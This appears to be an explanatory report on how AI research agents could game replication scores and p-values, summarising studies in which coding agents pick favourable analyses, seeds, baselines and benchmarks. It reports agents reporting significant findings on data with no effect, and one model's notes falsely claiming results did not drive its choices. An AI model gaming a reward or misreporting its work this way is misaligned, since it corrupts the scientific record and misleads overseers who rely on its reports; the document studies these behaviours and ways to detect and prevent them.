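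The replication formula in *The Certainty Bound* turns these shares into replication rates. If replications have 90% power, 79% of the researchers' significant results will be significant again, but only 44% of the agent's will. A predictor trained on the researchers' results would predict 79% for both. Nothing in the agent's paper would lower the prediction, because the sample size and reported statistics could be identical to those in an honest paper.

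With one planned analysis, a true hypothesis produces a significant result 16 times as often as a false one (80% against 5%). After 14 tries the ratio is only about two to one. With enough tries it approaches one to one, where a significant result is no evidence that the hypothesis is true.

The effect of searching depends on how many hypotheses are true and how much power the studies have. If only 10% of hypotheses are true, the share of significant results that are true falls from 64% to 18%. The share falls less when studies have low power. Hullman and colleagues explain that a significant result from a low-powered study is less likely to reflect a true effect. With 30% of hypotheses true and 15% power, only 56% of significant results from planned analyses are true. After 14 independent tries at each hypothesis, the share is 43%, since the search also finds many true effects that a single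 analysis would have missed.

These examples assume independent tries, so they are simpler than real searches. In practice, 14 overlapping analyses would do less harm, and an agent would have to run more of them for the same effect. This is a weak protection, because each analysis takes little effort to run.

Retraining the predictor on new replications would eventually correct its average forecast, but it would also penalize honest researchers. If half of the significant results in the training data came from searches like this one and half from single planned analyses, the predictor would learn a replication rate of about 62%, which is too high for the agent's results and too low for those from planned analyses. The predictor would need some information about the search to separate the two groups.

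### Telling gaming from improvement

An agent games its reward when it raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. A falling p-value isn't proof of this, because the agent may have planned a larger study. If a real effect is two standard errors from zero, a typical study gives a p-value of about 0.05. With four times as many participants, the standard error halves, so the effect is four standard errors from zero and a typical p-value is about 0.00006. The agent deserves the higher score, because a replication of the larger study is much more likely to succeed.

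If the effect does not exist, the larger study still has only a 5% chance of reaching significance, but a search lowers the p-value whether or not the effect is real. A practical test for any change an agent makes is whether it would still tend to lower the p-value if there were no effect. Similarly, work on strategic classification, the study of how people respond to models that score them, calls a response improvement if it changes the outcome that the model predicts, and gaming if it changes only the score.

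Adjusting for a variable closely related to the outcome removes noise, so an agent that chooses the adjustment in advance gets a more precise estimate. But Stefan and Schönbrodt found that trying out control variables raises the false-positive rate much more when those variables are related to the outcome. The same adjustment can be good practice or p-hacking, depending on whether the agent chose it before or after looking at the results, and the final analysis often doesn't show which.

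Altmejd and colleagues expected people to respond to their predictor both by changing their research and by changing only how they wrote it up. Findings about interactions had replicated poorly, so they thought scientists might stop looking for interactions or study them with larger samples, and they considered either change a possible improvement. Findings from longer papers had also replicated less often, so scientists might shorten their papers without changing the research, which would gradually make length less informative until it no longer helped prediction. They considered most gaming of this kind harmless but warned that anyone using such a model would need to plan for it.

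Their examples of features that people might game don't include the p-value, although their model relied on it heavily. Gaming the p-value is also more serious than gaming a paper's length, because searching for low p-values adds false findings to the literature, while shortening a paper doesn't change how likely its finding is to be true.

Scientists could face this incentive even if nobody trains an agent on the score. Altmejd and colleagues suggest that an editor might require authors to replicate their own study whenever its predicted chance of replication is below 0.7. Authors just below that threshold could avoid months of work by running a few more analyses to raise the prediction. In *Integrating measures of replicability into scholarly search*, Wu, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024) showed 17 researchers a tool in which trading programs score papers, and asked how it might help people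 search the literature. If search engines ranked papers by such a score, authors would have a reason to raise it.

We can infer from these incentives, and from how easy it is to search over analyses, that training an agent on the score would teach it to look for low p-values. The inference is strongest when the dataset is fixed, because the agent can't recruit more participants or measure anything more carefully, so it can lower the p-value mostly by choosing among analyses. An agent that could pay for new data would have an honest alternative, but running another analysis would usually still be cheaper.

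### Where the p-values from a search end up

Several statistical tests use the distribution of published p-values to check for p-hacking. A p-curve shows how the significant p-values from a group of studies are spread between 0 and 0.05. Without p-hacking, the curve is flat if there are no effects and highest near zero if the effects are real. A curve that rises towards 0.05 suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until the results just reached significance. The caliper test is simpler and compares the number of results just above and just below the significance threshold.

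These tests can detect a common human pattern. A researcher whose p-value is 0.07 might remove an outlier and get 0.055, then add a control and get 0.048. Each change is small, so the first p-value to cross the threshold usually lands just below it. Stefan and Schönbrodt describe an example from the inventors of the p-curve, who looked at articles that reported a result only with a control variable. The p-values in those articles were concentrated towards 0.05, while those in articles that reported the result both with and without the control were concentrated towards zero.

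An agent rewarded for the lowest possible p-value has no reason to stop at 0.048. The table shows how significant p-values are distributed when an agent makes independent tries and either stops at the first significant result or completes every try and reports the lowest p-value.

| Source of the significant results | Share with p below 0.01 | Share with p between 0.04 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, one analysis | 20% | 20% |
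| No effect, stopping at the first significant result | 20% | 20% |
| No effect, lowest of 14 tries | 26% | 15% |
| No effect, lowest of 100 tries | 64% | 1% |
| Real effect, one analysis with 80% power | 74% | 3% |

Stopping at the first success leaves the curve flat in this example because each independent try can land anywhere below 0.05. The number of results may still drop sharply just above 0.05, which a caliper test could detect. Reporting the lowest of 100 tries removes that drop and makes the p-curve resemble the curve for a real effect. An analyst who trusted the p-curve would then count the agent's most thorough searches as evidence that its findings were true. Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations fit this pattern. The curve breaks at 0.05 when researchers report the first or the lowest significant p-value, but declines smoothly when they always report the lowest p-value they found.

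This also limits what we can infer about agents from the record of human p-hacking. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) used text mining to collect p-values from published papers. They concluded that p-hacking was widespread but that its effect was probably weak compared with the real effects under study. That second conclusion applies to researchers who searched by hand and mostly wanted to get under 0.05.

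Even when humans do the p-hacking, all the existing tests for it need many p-values from comparable studies, so Stefan and Schönbrodt conclude that the tests can't show whether any single study was p-hacked. A single p-value of 0.048 might come from a planned analysis or from the fortieth one tried. A replicability predictor has to score one paper at a time, so it can't use these tests to decide which papers to mark down.

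A laboratory is in a better position than a journal because it can collect thousands of papers from the same agent and examine their p-values together. A cluster just below 0.05 would be good reason for suspicion. But a concentration near zero could mean that the agent studies real effects with good data, or that it runs hundreds of analyses and reports the best, and the laboratory can't tell which from the p-values alone.

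## What coding agents do when they choose the analysis

A laboratory that keeps an agent's run log can see how the agent searched for a result, and in 2026 several research teams studied such logs. They gave a dataset and a question to coding agents, which are language models that can read files and write and run code, and let the agents choose the analysis. Most of the agents were versions of Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Some prompts asked a neutral question and others asked for the most compelling finding in the data, so the teams could compare how agents behaved as the pressure for a result increased.

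### Neutral questions

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) asked 150 copies of Claude Code whether six features of trading in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had changed between 2015 and 2024. The agents all had the same instructions and the same set of about seven billion trade and price records, and they couldn't see each other's work. 100 of them ran on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6.

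The agents agreed when the prompt defined the quantity precisely. It defined the quoted bid-ask spread as the difference between the best prices offered by buyers and sellers, and all 150 agents found that the spread had fallen, typically by 6.2% a year. The prompt didn't define daily trading volume. The 90 agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, while the 60 that counted shares found a decline of about 4.6%. Both answers can be correct, because share prices rose over the decade. Someone could therefore choose an ordinary measure that gave whichever result they wanted to report.

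All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend over time, so most of the disagreement came from the choice of measure, which depended partly on the model. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used a variance ratio. Reruns of a single model therefore make many of the same choices. A search across several models would probably come closer to the independent tries assumed in the previous section's formulas.

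Gao and Xiao then tested whether feedback would make the agents agree more. Written criticism from AI reviewers left the spread of estimates almost unchanged. But after the agents read the five highest-rated reports, 62 of the 87 that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio. Agents that agree may be copying a highly rated example, so their agreement is weak evidence that a result is right.

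In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) removed one source of disagreement by telling the agents exactly which quantity to estimate. Their three datasets covered red cards and skin tone in football, a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, and American election surveys. They used four models from Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family, all released in 2025. In the election surveys, the estimated link between watching television news and holding inconsistent political views still ranged from negative to positive. That range covers all their prompts, including some that were far from neutral.

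The team also had a second AI model read the full transcript of every run. It rejected about a third of the 4,946 runs, for faults such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. Even among runs with the neutral prompt, it rejected 23%. Disagreement remained among the runs that passed, so bad analyses weren't the only cause.

Variation of this kind is p-hacking only if the agent, or someone choosing among its reports, lets the results decide which measure to use. These experiments show how much room there is to do that, and how little time and money it takes. Gao and Xiao's median agent finished its first report on all six questions in 53 minutes, for $3.17.

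### Stated beliefs

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether an agent's results would follow a belief stated in its prompt. The study used four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. Each agent ran on Sonnet 4.6 and received a short paragraph describing its belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. No prompt told an agent to p-hack or to reach a particular result.

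The agents fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 to report. On all four questions, their reports tended to agree with their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the gap between the two sides' estimates was 72% as large as the gap among human researchers who had analysed the same surveys. A smaller gap remained after the team shuffled the data so that immigration had no relationship with attitudes to welfare, so the agents' choices could produce a disagreement even when there was no real effect.

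In the agents' logs, the two sides had nearly identical results in the first round. The gap widened over later rounds and again when the agents chose what to report. In one example, two agents saw almost the same small negative estimate. The agent with anti-immigration views took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The agent with pro-immigration views suspected that other differences between countries were responsible and decided to control for country and year. A careful economist could defend either response, but each agent doubted a result only when it conflicted with the agent's views.

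Statistical significance diverged even more than the estimates. The average z-values of the two sides differed by 0.6 among the human researchers. For the agents, the main text of the paper reports 5.7, although Gunsilius and colleagues point out that one of its figures implies 4.2. Either difference is large enough to turn a null result into a highly significant one.

Reviewers accepted most of the resulting analyses. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and Miao and colleagues limited their results to those. Three human experts reviewed each report in a sample of 40, and at least two of the three accepted 31 of the reports. The reviewers had roughly the same information as a reader of a published paper, and a replicability predictor has no more than that. The team proposes instead to compare each result with the other analyses that agents might have reported.

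Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration surveys with newer models and got a different answer. They ran Claude Code on Opus 4.7 and Codex on GPT-5.5, 20 times each. An anti-immigration belief in the prompt changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or their conclusions.

In their runs with a neutral prompt, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of human teams. Its written plans implied only about 20, and every run went beyond its plan. About 23% of Claude Code's estimates were significant in one direction or the other, so an average run gave it roughly a dozen significant results that it could have put in a headline.

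### Requests for supporting results

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried an explicit instruction to select results that supported the hypothesis. With it, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, while its estimates hardly changed.

The confirmatory prompt changed how agents drew conclusions from their estimates. An agent might begin with a rule such as accepting the hypothesis only if four of six estimates are negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, Claude Code tended to omit its rule altogether rather than weaken it. This would make little difference to a predictor that used every estimate from the run. But predictors usually score the result that the paper presents as its main finding, and the agent chooses that result.

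Bertran and colleagues compared five prompts on the same tasks. The first called the hypothesis implausible, the second was neutral and the third called it plausible. The fourth asked the agent to find supporting analyses within normal practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking prompt than with the most sceptical one on the election surveys, and 66 points higher on the programming trial. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible had a comparatively modest effect. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that asking for support moved agents' conclusions much more than stating an opinion did.

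The stronger requests also made the work worse. The AI auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the first three prompts, but 53% and 57% under the last two. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rejection rate rose from 3–8% to 41% and 48%. An auditor with access to the transcripts can therefore catch a good deal of forced analysis, but not all of it, because the prompts still shifted the conclusions of the runs that passed.

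Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of pressure in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, with 640 runs on four published papers with null or near-null results. The wording of the request affected whether the models refused. According to Miao and colleagues, two earlier studies, apparently this one and that of Bertran and colleagues, show that explicit prompting can lead agents to inflate their estimates, while standard or one-sided framing has only modest effects. A model that refuses a request may therefore comply when it is worded differently.

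### One compelling finding where there is nothing to find

Gunsilius and colleagues gave the agents in their main experiment a milder request. The team simulated trials of a programme to help people into work, each with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured after six and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them. A codebook fixed the basic statistical method, but the agent could choose the outcome, the measurement date, which participants to include and the control variables. The team asked the agent for one compelling, defensible finding to motivate the next study, and told it to explain its choice and discuss the finding's exploratory nature.

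Four models each analysed about 100 of these datasets. The third column of the table, calculated with the formula from the previous section, shows how many independent tries would reach significance equally often. The last two columns cover only the reports with a significant main result.

| Model | Reports with p ≤ 0.05 | Equivalent independent tries | Median number of tests the agent said it ran | Opening gives no concrete reason for doubt |
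|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 76 | 90 | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 41 | 312 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 26 | 342 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 15 | 378 | 35% |

Opus did best of the four, but it still reported significant results more than ten times as often as the 5% expected from one planned test.

The number of tests doesn't explain the ranking, since Luna reported significant results most often but, by its own count, ran the fewest tests. Opus ran more than 300 tests on each dataset, so it almost certainly found some significant results nearly every time and must often have chosen not to report them. The models seem to differ mainly in how they choose what to report, although the test counts come from the agents themselves and Luna may have omitted more tests than the others.

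The two Claude models also warned more often that their findings were weak. In 65% of Sonnet's significant reports and 54% of Opus's, the opening said that the finding failed, for example because it was consistent with chance, compared with 1% of Luna's. A careful reader would discount a finding with that warning. But the agents never returned a p-value corrected for the number of tests for their main finding, so a predictor that used only the reported statistics would miss the warning.

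A model might behave differently if simulated data look artificial to it. To check this, the team repeated the exercise, with Luna only, on data from three published economics studies. Two were randomised trials, one of a workplace wellness programme and one of financial information for working mothers. In both, the team shuffled the record of who had received the treatment, which removes any real effect but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. The third was a survey on ethical shopping, to which the team added an imaginary treatment.

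Luna analysed 34 versions of each dataset. It reported a significant effect in all 34 versions of the wellness study, 33 of the study of mothers and 32 of the shopping survey. The team had removed names and changed dates so that the agent wouldn't recognise the studies, and a search of the logs found no mention of the studies. The high rate on simulated data therefore wasn't just a result of using simulated data, at least for this model.

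In another version of the simulation, the team gave the programme a real effect on employment after 12 months, with some knock-on effects on hours, earnings and training. The agent, Luna, reported a significant result every time. When the effect on employment was 6.2 percentage points, in 12 of 99 datasets Luna led with an outcome that the programme hadn't changed. The team then ran Luna's chosen analyses on thousands of new simulated datasets to see how well its findings held up.

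| Effect on employment | Luna's reports with p ≤ 0.05 | Same kind of analysis significant in new data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | about 5% |
| 6.2 percentage points | 100% | 68% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 100% | 98% |

The first column of results barely changes, while the second ranges from almost never to almost always. Most replication projects count only effects in the original direction, which would halve the 5%. Exact p-values would separate the three cases somewhat better, but a predictor trained on ordinary papers would still predict that far more than one in 20 of the significant findings in the first row will replicate.

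### The minimum-wage data

Those datasets let the agent choose among many unrelated outcomes. Gunsilius and colleagues also tested a much narrower question, using data from a well-known 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania hadn't. Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the rise and compared how employment changed. The agents had to make the same comparison, and the prompt asked them to explore several defensible analyses and lead with the most statistically compelling finding.

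On the full data, Luna estimated that the higher minimum wage added 2.97 employees per restaurant (p = 0.025). One of the main estimates in the original paper was 2.30 (p = 0.055). The two analyses are very similar, but Luna left managers out of the employee count, used a different formula for the standard error and kept some restaurants that Card and Krueger had dropped. Any of these choices would look routine in a published paper.

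To find out whether the result had influenced these choices, the team reran Luna on about 3,000 random samples of 150 restaurants each and recorded whether it chose the same analysis again. It did so in 12.6% of the samples where that analysis gave a p-value at least as low as the original 0.025, and in 7.2% of the others. The team's selection multiplier measures how many times more likely an agent is to report an analysis when its p-value is favourable than it is overall. Luna's multiplier was 1.72. In the simulated trials with no effects, the median multiplier was 19, so a well-defined question seems to have reduced selection considerably but not eliminated it.

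Agents could count employees in several ways, and could include or leave out controls for the restaurant chain. For each rerun, the team recalculated the agent's final analysis with the other common options and noted which gave the lowest p-value. Agents chose each option at least twice as often when it gave the lowest p-value, and in one case 12.6 times as often. A fixed preference for one measure is an unlikely explanation, since it wouldn't depend on which restaurants happened to be in the sample.

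Agents often defaulted to Luna's original measure, full-time-equivalent staff without managers. They chose it 39% of the time even when another measure would have given a lower p-value, so significance wasn't the only influence on their choices. Models from two companies reviewed the analyses and judged between 98.5% and 99.5% of them methodologically sound. The agents were searching among reasonable options, so checking whether each analysis was reasonable could not reveal the search.

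The agents' reported p-values also clustered just below 0.05, mostly because the agents changed the specification, including the choice of employment measure. Like human p-hackers, many of these agents seem to have treated significance as good enough. They weren't rewarded for lowering the p-value further, so the cluster might not appear in an agent trained on a replication score.

The agents worked in an order that made selection easy. In 97.9% of the reruns, the agent estimated results before it saved any analysis script. About a quarter of the agents edited their final analysis script after they started writing the report.

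### Why the results conflict

The team repeated the minimum-wage experiment with three stronger models. The two from OpenAI behaved much like Luna, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 didn't.

| Model | Chose its original analysis again when the p-value was favourable | Chose it again otherwise | Selection multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 |
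| GPT-6.1-Sol | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, disguised data | 77.7% | 77.2% | 1.01 |

Sonnet chose nearly the same analysis every time, whatever the result. In 97% of its runs, it openly declined to lead with the most statistically compelling finding. In one of those runs, it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence." Luna did so in 3 of 3,000 runs and Sol in none.

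Sonnet might have stuck to one analysis because it had memorized the published study, which it named in 18.7% of its runs. To test this, the team disguised the variable names, dates and places. The disguise was imperfect, as Sonnet still named the study in 10.6% of runs. But there was again no sign of selection, so memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Yet the same model reported significant results in 74% of the simulated datasets with no effects. The prompts may account for some of the difference. The minimum-wage prompt asked for the most statistically compelling result, which a model trained to avoid p-hacking could recognise and refuse. The simulated-trial prompt asked for a compelling and defensible finding, which sounds like an ordinary request from a colleague. The tasks may also matter, since the minimum-wage question has an obvious standard analysis, while the simulated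 trial offered 18 combinations of outcome and date with no reason to prefer one. The experiments changed the prompt and the task together, so they can't separate the two explanations, but they do show that a model can pass one test for p-hacking and fail another.

The evidence on stated beliefs also conflicts, and the age of the model seems to matter there. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment with the original prompts. With Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the first study, they got nearly the same result. Of the agents whose analyses passed review, 13 of 18 with anti-immigration views and 9 of 19 with pro-immigration views reported significant effects in the direction of their beliefs. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did. The earlier null result from Alizadeh and colleagues, with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, fits this pattern.

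Luna still selected which result to lead with, even though it had resisted a stated belief. In another test on the immigration surveys, the prompt came from an imaginary researcher at a think tank that favours immigration, who wanted the most compelling finding for a policy discussion. Luna tried six measures of support for the welfare state, and all gave negative estimates. It led with support for the unemployed, which had the clearest negative estimate (p = 0.012), although that finding didn't suit a group that favours immigration. When the team reran the test on samples of countries, the selection multiplier was 2.42. With a prompt from an anti-immigration group, 11 of 20 runs led with the same analysis, compared with 13 of 20 for the original prompt.

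So Luna chose its analysis by the strength of the result, regardless of its client's politics. For an agent rewarded on predicted replication, this is more worrying than political bias, because the reward depends on how strong a finding is and not on whose side it supports. Luna's notes were also misleading. It wrote that its extra regressions were a check on breadth and that results were not driving its decisions, but its behaviour across the reruns showed that results were driving them.

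Findings about particular models go out of date quickly. The belief effect that Miao and colleagues described in July 2026 had disappeared from newer models by November. According to Gunsilius and colleagues, Queen and Zou (2026) found in *The shelf life of LLM findings* that most published findings about language models disappear or shrink within 15 months. The percentages in this section will probably change just as quickly, and they could rise or fall. A laboratory would need to repeat such tests on every new model it trains, with more than one kind of request.

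### From prompts to training

In all these experiments, the pressure to find something came from a few sentences in a prompt. Nobody trained an agent on a replication score, or on any other reward that included the p-value. The results show that agents can search selectively, and that some do so after a mild request, but not how often an agent would learn to do this from a reward or how far it would go.

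Training could produce more selection than a prompt does. Sonnet could refuse a request for the most compelling result, but training changes the model itself. If runs that declined to search scored lower than runs that searched, training would tend to make refusals less common. The effect could also be smaller than these experiments suggest, because an agent might find it easier to raise the score by choosing large datasets or changing its wording, and a laboratory could penalise the searches it detected.

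The variation that Gao and Xiao found under neutral prompts also matters for training, because many training methods run an agent several times on the same task and reinforce whatever the highest-scoring runs did. Suppose there is no effect, and eight runs each report one honest analysis. If the analyses were independent, there would be a 34% chance that at least one was significant, and the training would reinforce that run.

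Over many datasets, rewarding lucky runs would teach the agent to look at several results before choosing a measure, even if it had no such habit at first, because doing so would raise its score on nearly every dataset. The agent wouldn't learn to prefer any particular measure, because the lucky one would keep changing.

Agents can work differently when told to. In a smaller experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna a menu of 108 regressions and a rule for choosing among them. The rules included reporting a specification named in advance, whatever the result, and reporting the most extreme estimate in the client's favour. Luna followed its assigned rule exactly in every rerun, and under the first rule its selection multiplier was 1. No one has yet tested whether an agent would keep to such a rule while its training rewarded it for lower p-values.

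## Seeds and hyperparameters in machine-learning experiments

The agents in the previous section reused the same observations in every attempt because someone else had collected the data. An agent running machine-learning experiments produces its own data. A typical experiment trains a new method and an established one, called the baseline, and compares their scores on a benchmark, a standard dataset with an agreed measure of success. Training involves chance because a model usually starts from random weights and sees the examples in a random order. The seed fixes these random choices, so the agent can get another score by training again with a different seed, as often as its computing budget allows.

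This makes both honest work and gaming easier. An agent that wants a more precise estimate can run more seeds and report them all. But scores from different seeds are nearly independent, so an agent that picks among them gains about as much from each extra try as the formula for repeated tries predicts. An agent searching through one dataset gains less because its tries overlap. With small models, the extra runs are cheap. In one project, Anthropic paid about $22 for each hour of an agent's research, including the cost of training models. In another, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to stop a small language model from deceiving people, and Claude submitted more than 150 attempts.

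Long before agents ran machine-learning experiments, researchers knew that chance could affect the results. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) credits Reimers and Gurevych with showing that the choice of seed can change the reported results of systems that label the words in a text. Henderson and colleagues documented large variation in the results of deep reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. Bouthillier and colleagues studied three sources of variation in benchmark results: the sample of data, the initial weights and the choice of hyperparameters, all of which an agent can exploit.

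### Reporting the best seeds

Suppose a new method is no better than the baseline, and its score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the agent runs ten seeds and reports the highest score, that score will on average be 0.77 points above the method's true average.

| Seeds tried | Average lead of the best seed over the method's true average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 points |
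| 5 | 0.58 points |
| 10 | 0.77 points |
| 100 | 1.25 points |
| 1,000 | 1.62 points |

The lead grows slowly, so an agent gets most of the benefit from the first few dozen runs.

A single score has no p-value, so an agent rewarded for low p-values has to report several runs. It might train the new method with 20 seeds and report the best five as if they were the only ones. Their average is about 0.6 points too high, and dropping the low scores also reduces the standard deviation from 0.5 points to about 0.25. A t-test against five ordinary baseline runs would typically give a p-value of about 0.04. If the agent also reports the worst five of 20 baseline runs, the gap between the two averages doubles and the p-value typically falls below 0.001.

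Picking the best five of 20 seeds for each of two methods takes 40 training runs. An agent making independent tries at a p-value of 0.001 would need 693 tries for an even chance of getting one. Picking seeds is much more efficient because 20 runs contain 15,504 different sets of five, and choosing a set for each method allows about 240 million comparisons. A psychologist could do the same only by deleting participants at will. Seeds are arbitrary numbers, so a gap in the list looks less suspicious than a missing participant.

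Agents can also select lucky runs without meaning to. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a loop, popularised by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent proposes a change to a program, tests it and keeps it only if the score improves. If an agent in such a loop tried 100 worthless changes and ran each one once, it would keep about four, and its final score would be about 1.25 points too high. Fixing the seed wouldn't necessarily help, since a change to the code can alter how the program uses its random numbers. In one public run of Karpathy's loop, the last change the agent kept was a switch from seed 42 to seed 137. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* treats changing seeds as a known way for agents in such loops to game their score.

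*PACE* (2026) measured how often this kind of loop accepts a false improvement. Its agents could modify themselves, and their test scores varied because language models choose words partly at random. Agents that accepted every apparent gain made between 13 and 21 changes per run. When the researchers checked these changes with the randomness switched off, they judged 72% to 100% of them false. For the smallest model, the accumulated changes lowered accuracy on unseen questions by 4.9 points. Agents that kept a change only if it passed a statistical test made fewer than one per run. Their accuracy stayed at its starting level, so the experiment is better evidence that a test keeps out false improvements than that it lets real ones in.

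### Adding seeds until the result is significant

An agent can report every seed and still mislead if it decides when to stop by looking at the p-value. Suppose it compares two equally good methods after five seeds each, then keeps adding five more to each and testing again. The chance of a false positive is 5% at the first test and rises to 14% by the fifth, 19% by the tenth and 37% by the hundredth.

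Human researchers run out of participants, but an agent can always draw another seed and test again. With no limit on the number of tests, the chance of reaching significance approaches 100%. It rises slowly, though, and is still only a little over half after 1,000 tests. Stopping at the first significant result also tends to leave the p-value just under 0.05, so an agent rewarded for very low p-values would gain more by picking its best seeds.

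Deciding the number of seeds beforehand removes the problem. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) fixed the tasks, the statistical test and the number of seeds (48 per task) before testing whether an agent's changes to its own code had improved it, and used seeds that no earlier evaluation had used. The edited agent completed 45.2% of its attempts, compared with 41.6% for the original (p < 0.0001). *PACE* proposes another solution, an "anytime-valid" test, which keeps its false-positive rate no matter when the agent stops.

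### Tuning the new method more than the baseline

Most methods work well only with suitable hyperparameters, and finding them takes trial runs. Suppose the new method and the baseline are equally good, and the performance of each varies across reasonable settings with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the agent tries 50 settings for the new method and five for the baseline, then keeps the best of each, the new method will score about 1.1 points higher on average.

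Running both methods again with fresh seeds won't remove this lead, because the chosen settings are better than the baseline's. A replication that copies the settings will therefore succeed, and a predictor that gave the finding a high probability of replicating will be right. Yet the claim that the new method is better is false, as tuning the baseline equally would show. Melis and colleagues found in 2018 that new methods often lose their advantage when someone tunes the established methods more thoroughly, according to a review cited in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments* (Berrar, 2024).

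Tuning the baseline as much as the new method needn't take much human effort. Fortune (2026) reports that critics of Karpathy's loop compared it to AutoML, a set of automated tuning methods that companies had already used for years. An agent that can tune its own method can also tune the baseline, but rewarding it for the gap between the two gives it an incentive to tune the baseline less.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) compared an agent with a random search that had the same starting point and the same budget for each experiment. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, adjusted the training of programs that steer spacecraft. On a docking task, the agent found a program that met the safety requirements and the random search never did. The comparison controls for the number of experiments, so it is good evidence that the agent's choices were better than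 chance. It doesn't show that the resulting program would beat a well-tuned rival.

The code itself may be another source of luck, because two programs can implement the same idea with different details and get different scores. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write independent programs for the same ideas on 31 classification tasks, then compared the programs a selection procedure picked with fresh implementations of the same ideas. The selected programs scored 0.38 or 0.45 points higher, depending on how the agents worked. The evidence is fragile, because in one analysis the advantage fell from 0.33 points to 0.01 when the team removed a single task. The team's four main tests, which covered a different question, also found nothing significant. If the effect is real, a score may overstate an idea's value even when the agent has averaged it over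 many seeds.

### Choosing the benchmark or the metric afterwards

An agent can also compare methods fairly on many benchmarks and then leave some of them out of the paper. Suppose it tests two equally good methods on 44 datasets, and the new one wins on 22. If it omits 14 of the 22 losses, the paper reports 22 wins out of 30 (p = 0.016). Papers rarely use every available benchmark, so a reader would have no particular reason to ask about the other 14.

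An agent can also exploit the choice of metric. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, can have higher overall accuracy than its rival but do worse on rare categories. An agent that calculates several measures can lead with whichever one favours its method. Hullman and colleagues add that machine-learning researchers sometimes filter the data in ways that make the problem easier and, like psychologists, may decide how to transform the data after seeing results.

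### What the p-value tests

A p-value calculated from seeds measures only how often differences between seeds would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two methods had the same average score on this dataset with these settings. Two different methods almost never have exactly the same average, so with enough seeds nearly any comparison becomes significant. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.5 points, a gap of about 0.3 points is significant with 20 seeds per method, and a gap of about 0.04 points is significant with 1,000.

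Such a result is very weak evidence about other datasets. Suppose the new method's advantage over the baseline varies across datasets, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. With 100 seeds per method, about 89% of datasets would show a significant difference. Most of these differences would appear again with fresh seeds on the same dataset, but the method that was ahead would have only a 50% chance of being ahead on a new one. An agent that tested a few datasets and reported only the most favourable could therefore present accurate numbers and an extremely low p-value for a method with no general advantage.

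Treating the dataset or task as the unit of analysis avoids this. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, for example, averaged the 48 seeds within each task and tested whether the improvement held across tasks. Adding seeds then makes each task's result more precise without increasing the sample size, which is the number of tasks.

Jain and Linares dealt with trivial differences in another way. Their system credits an improvement only if the average over fresh seeds beats the baseline by at least two standard deviations of the baseline's scores. That standard deviation measures the spread of single runs, so it doesn't shrink as the agent runs more seeds. In the running example, the method would have to gain a full point, however many seeds the agent used. The drawback is that the system would reject a real gain of half a point.

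### How often benchmark results replicate

Berrar calculated replication probabilities for two common kinds of machine-learning experiment. He defines a replication as a repeat of the comparison on new data from the same population, so rerunning the experiment on the original data with new seeds would not count.

The first kind compares two classifiers across many datasets. In Berrar's example, one classifier wins on 29 of 44 datasets (p = 0.049). If its true win rate is 29 out of 44, a repeat experiment has a 57% chance of again finding it significantly better. But the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 80%, and over that range the chance of replication goes from 2.5% to 99%.

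The other kind compares two classifiers on a single dataset by ten-fold cross-validation. Here a p-value of 0.05 implies a 52% chance of replication.

Berrar checked these calculations by simulation, comparing standard algorithms on artificial datasets and repeating each comparison 1,000 times with new data. Results near the threshold replicated about half the time. In one comparison with a typical p-value of 0.05, 45% of the repeats were significant. A result needed a p-value of about 0.003 to have a 95% chance of replicating.

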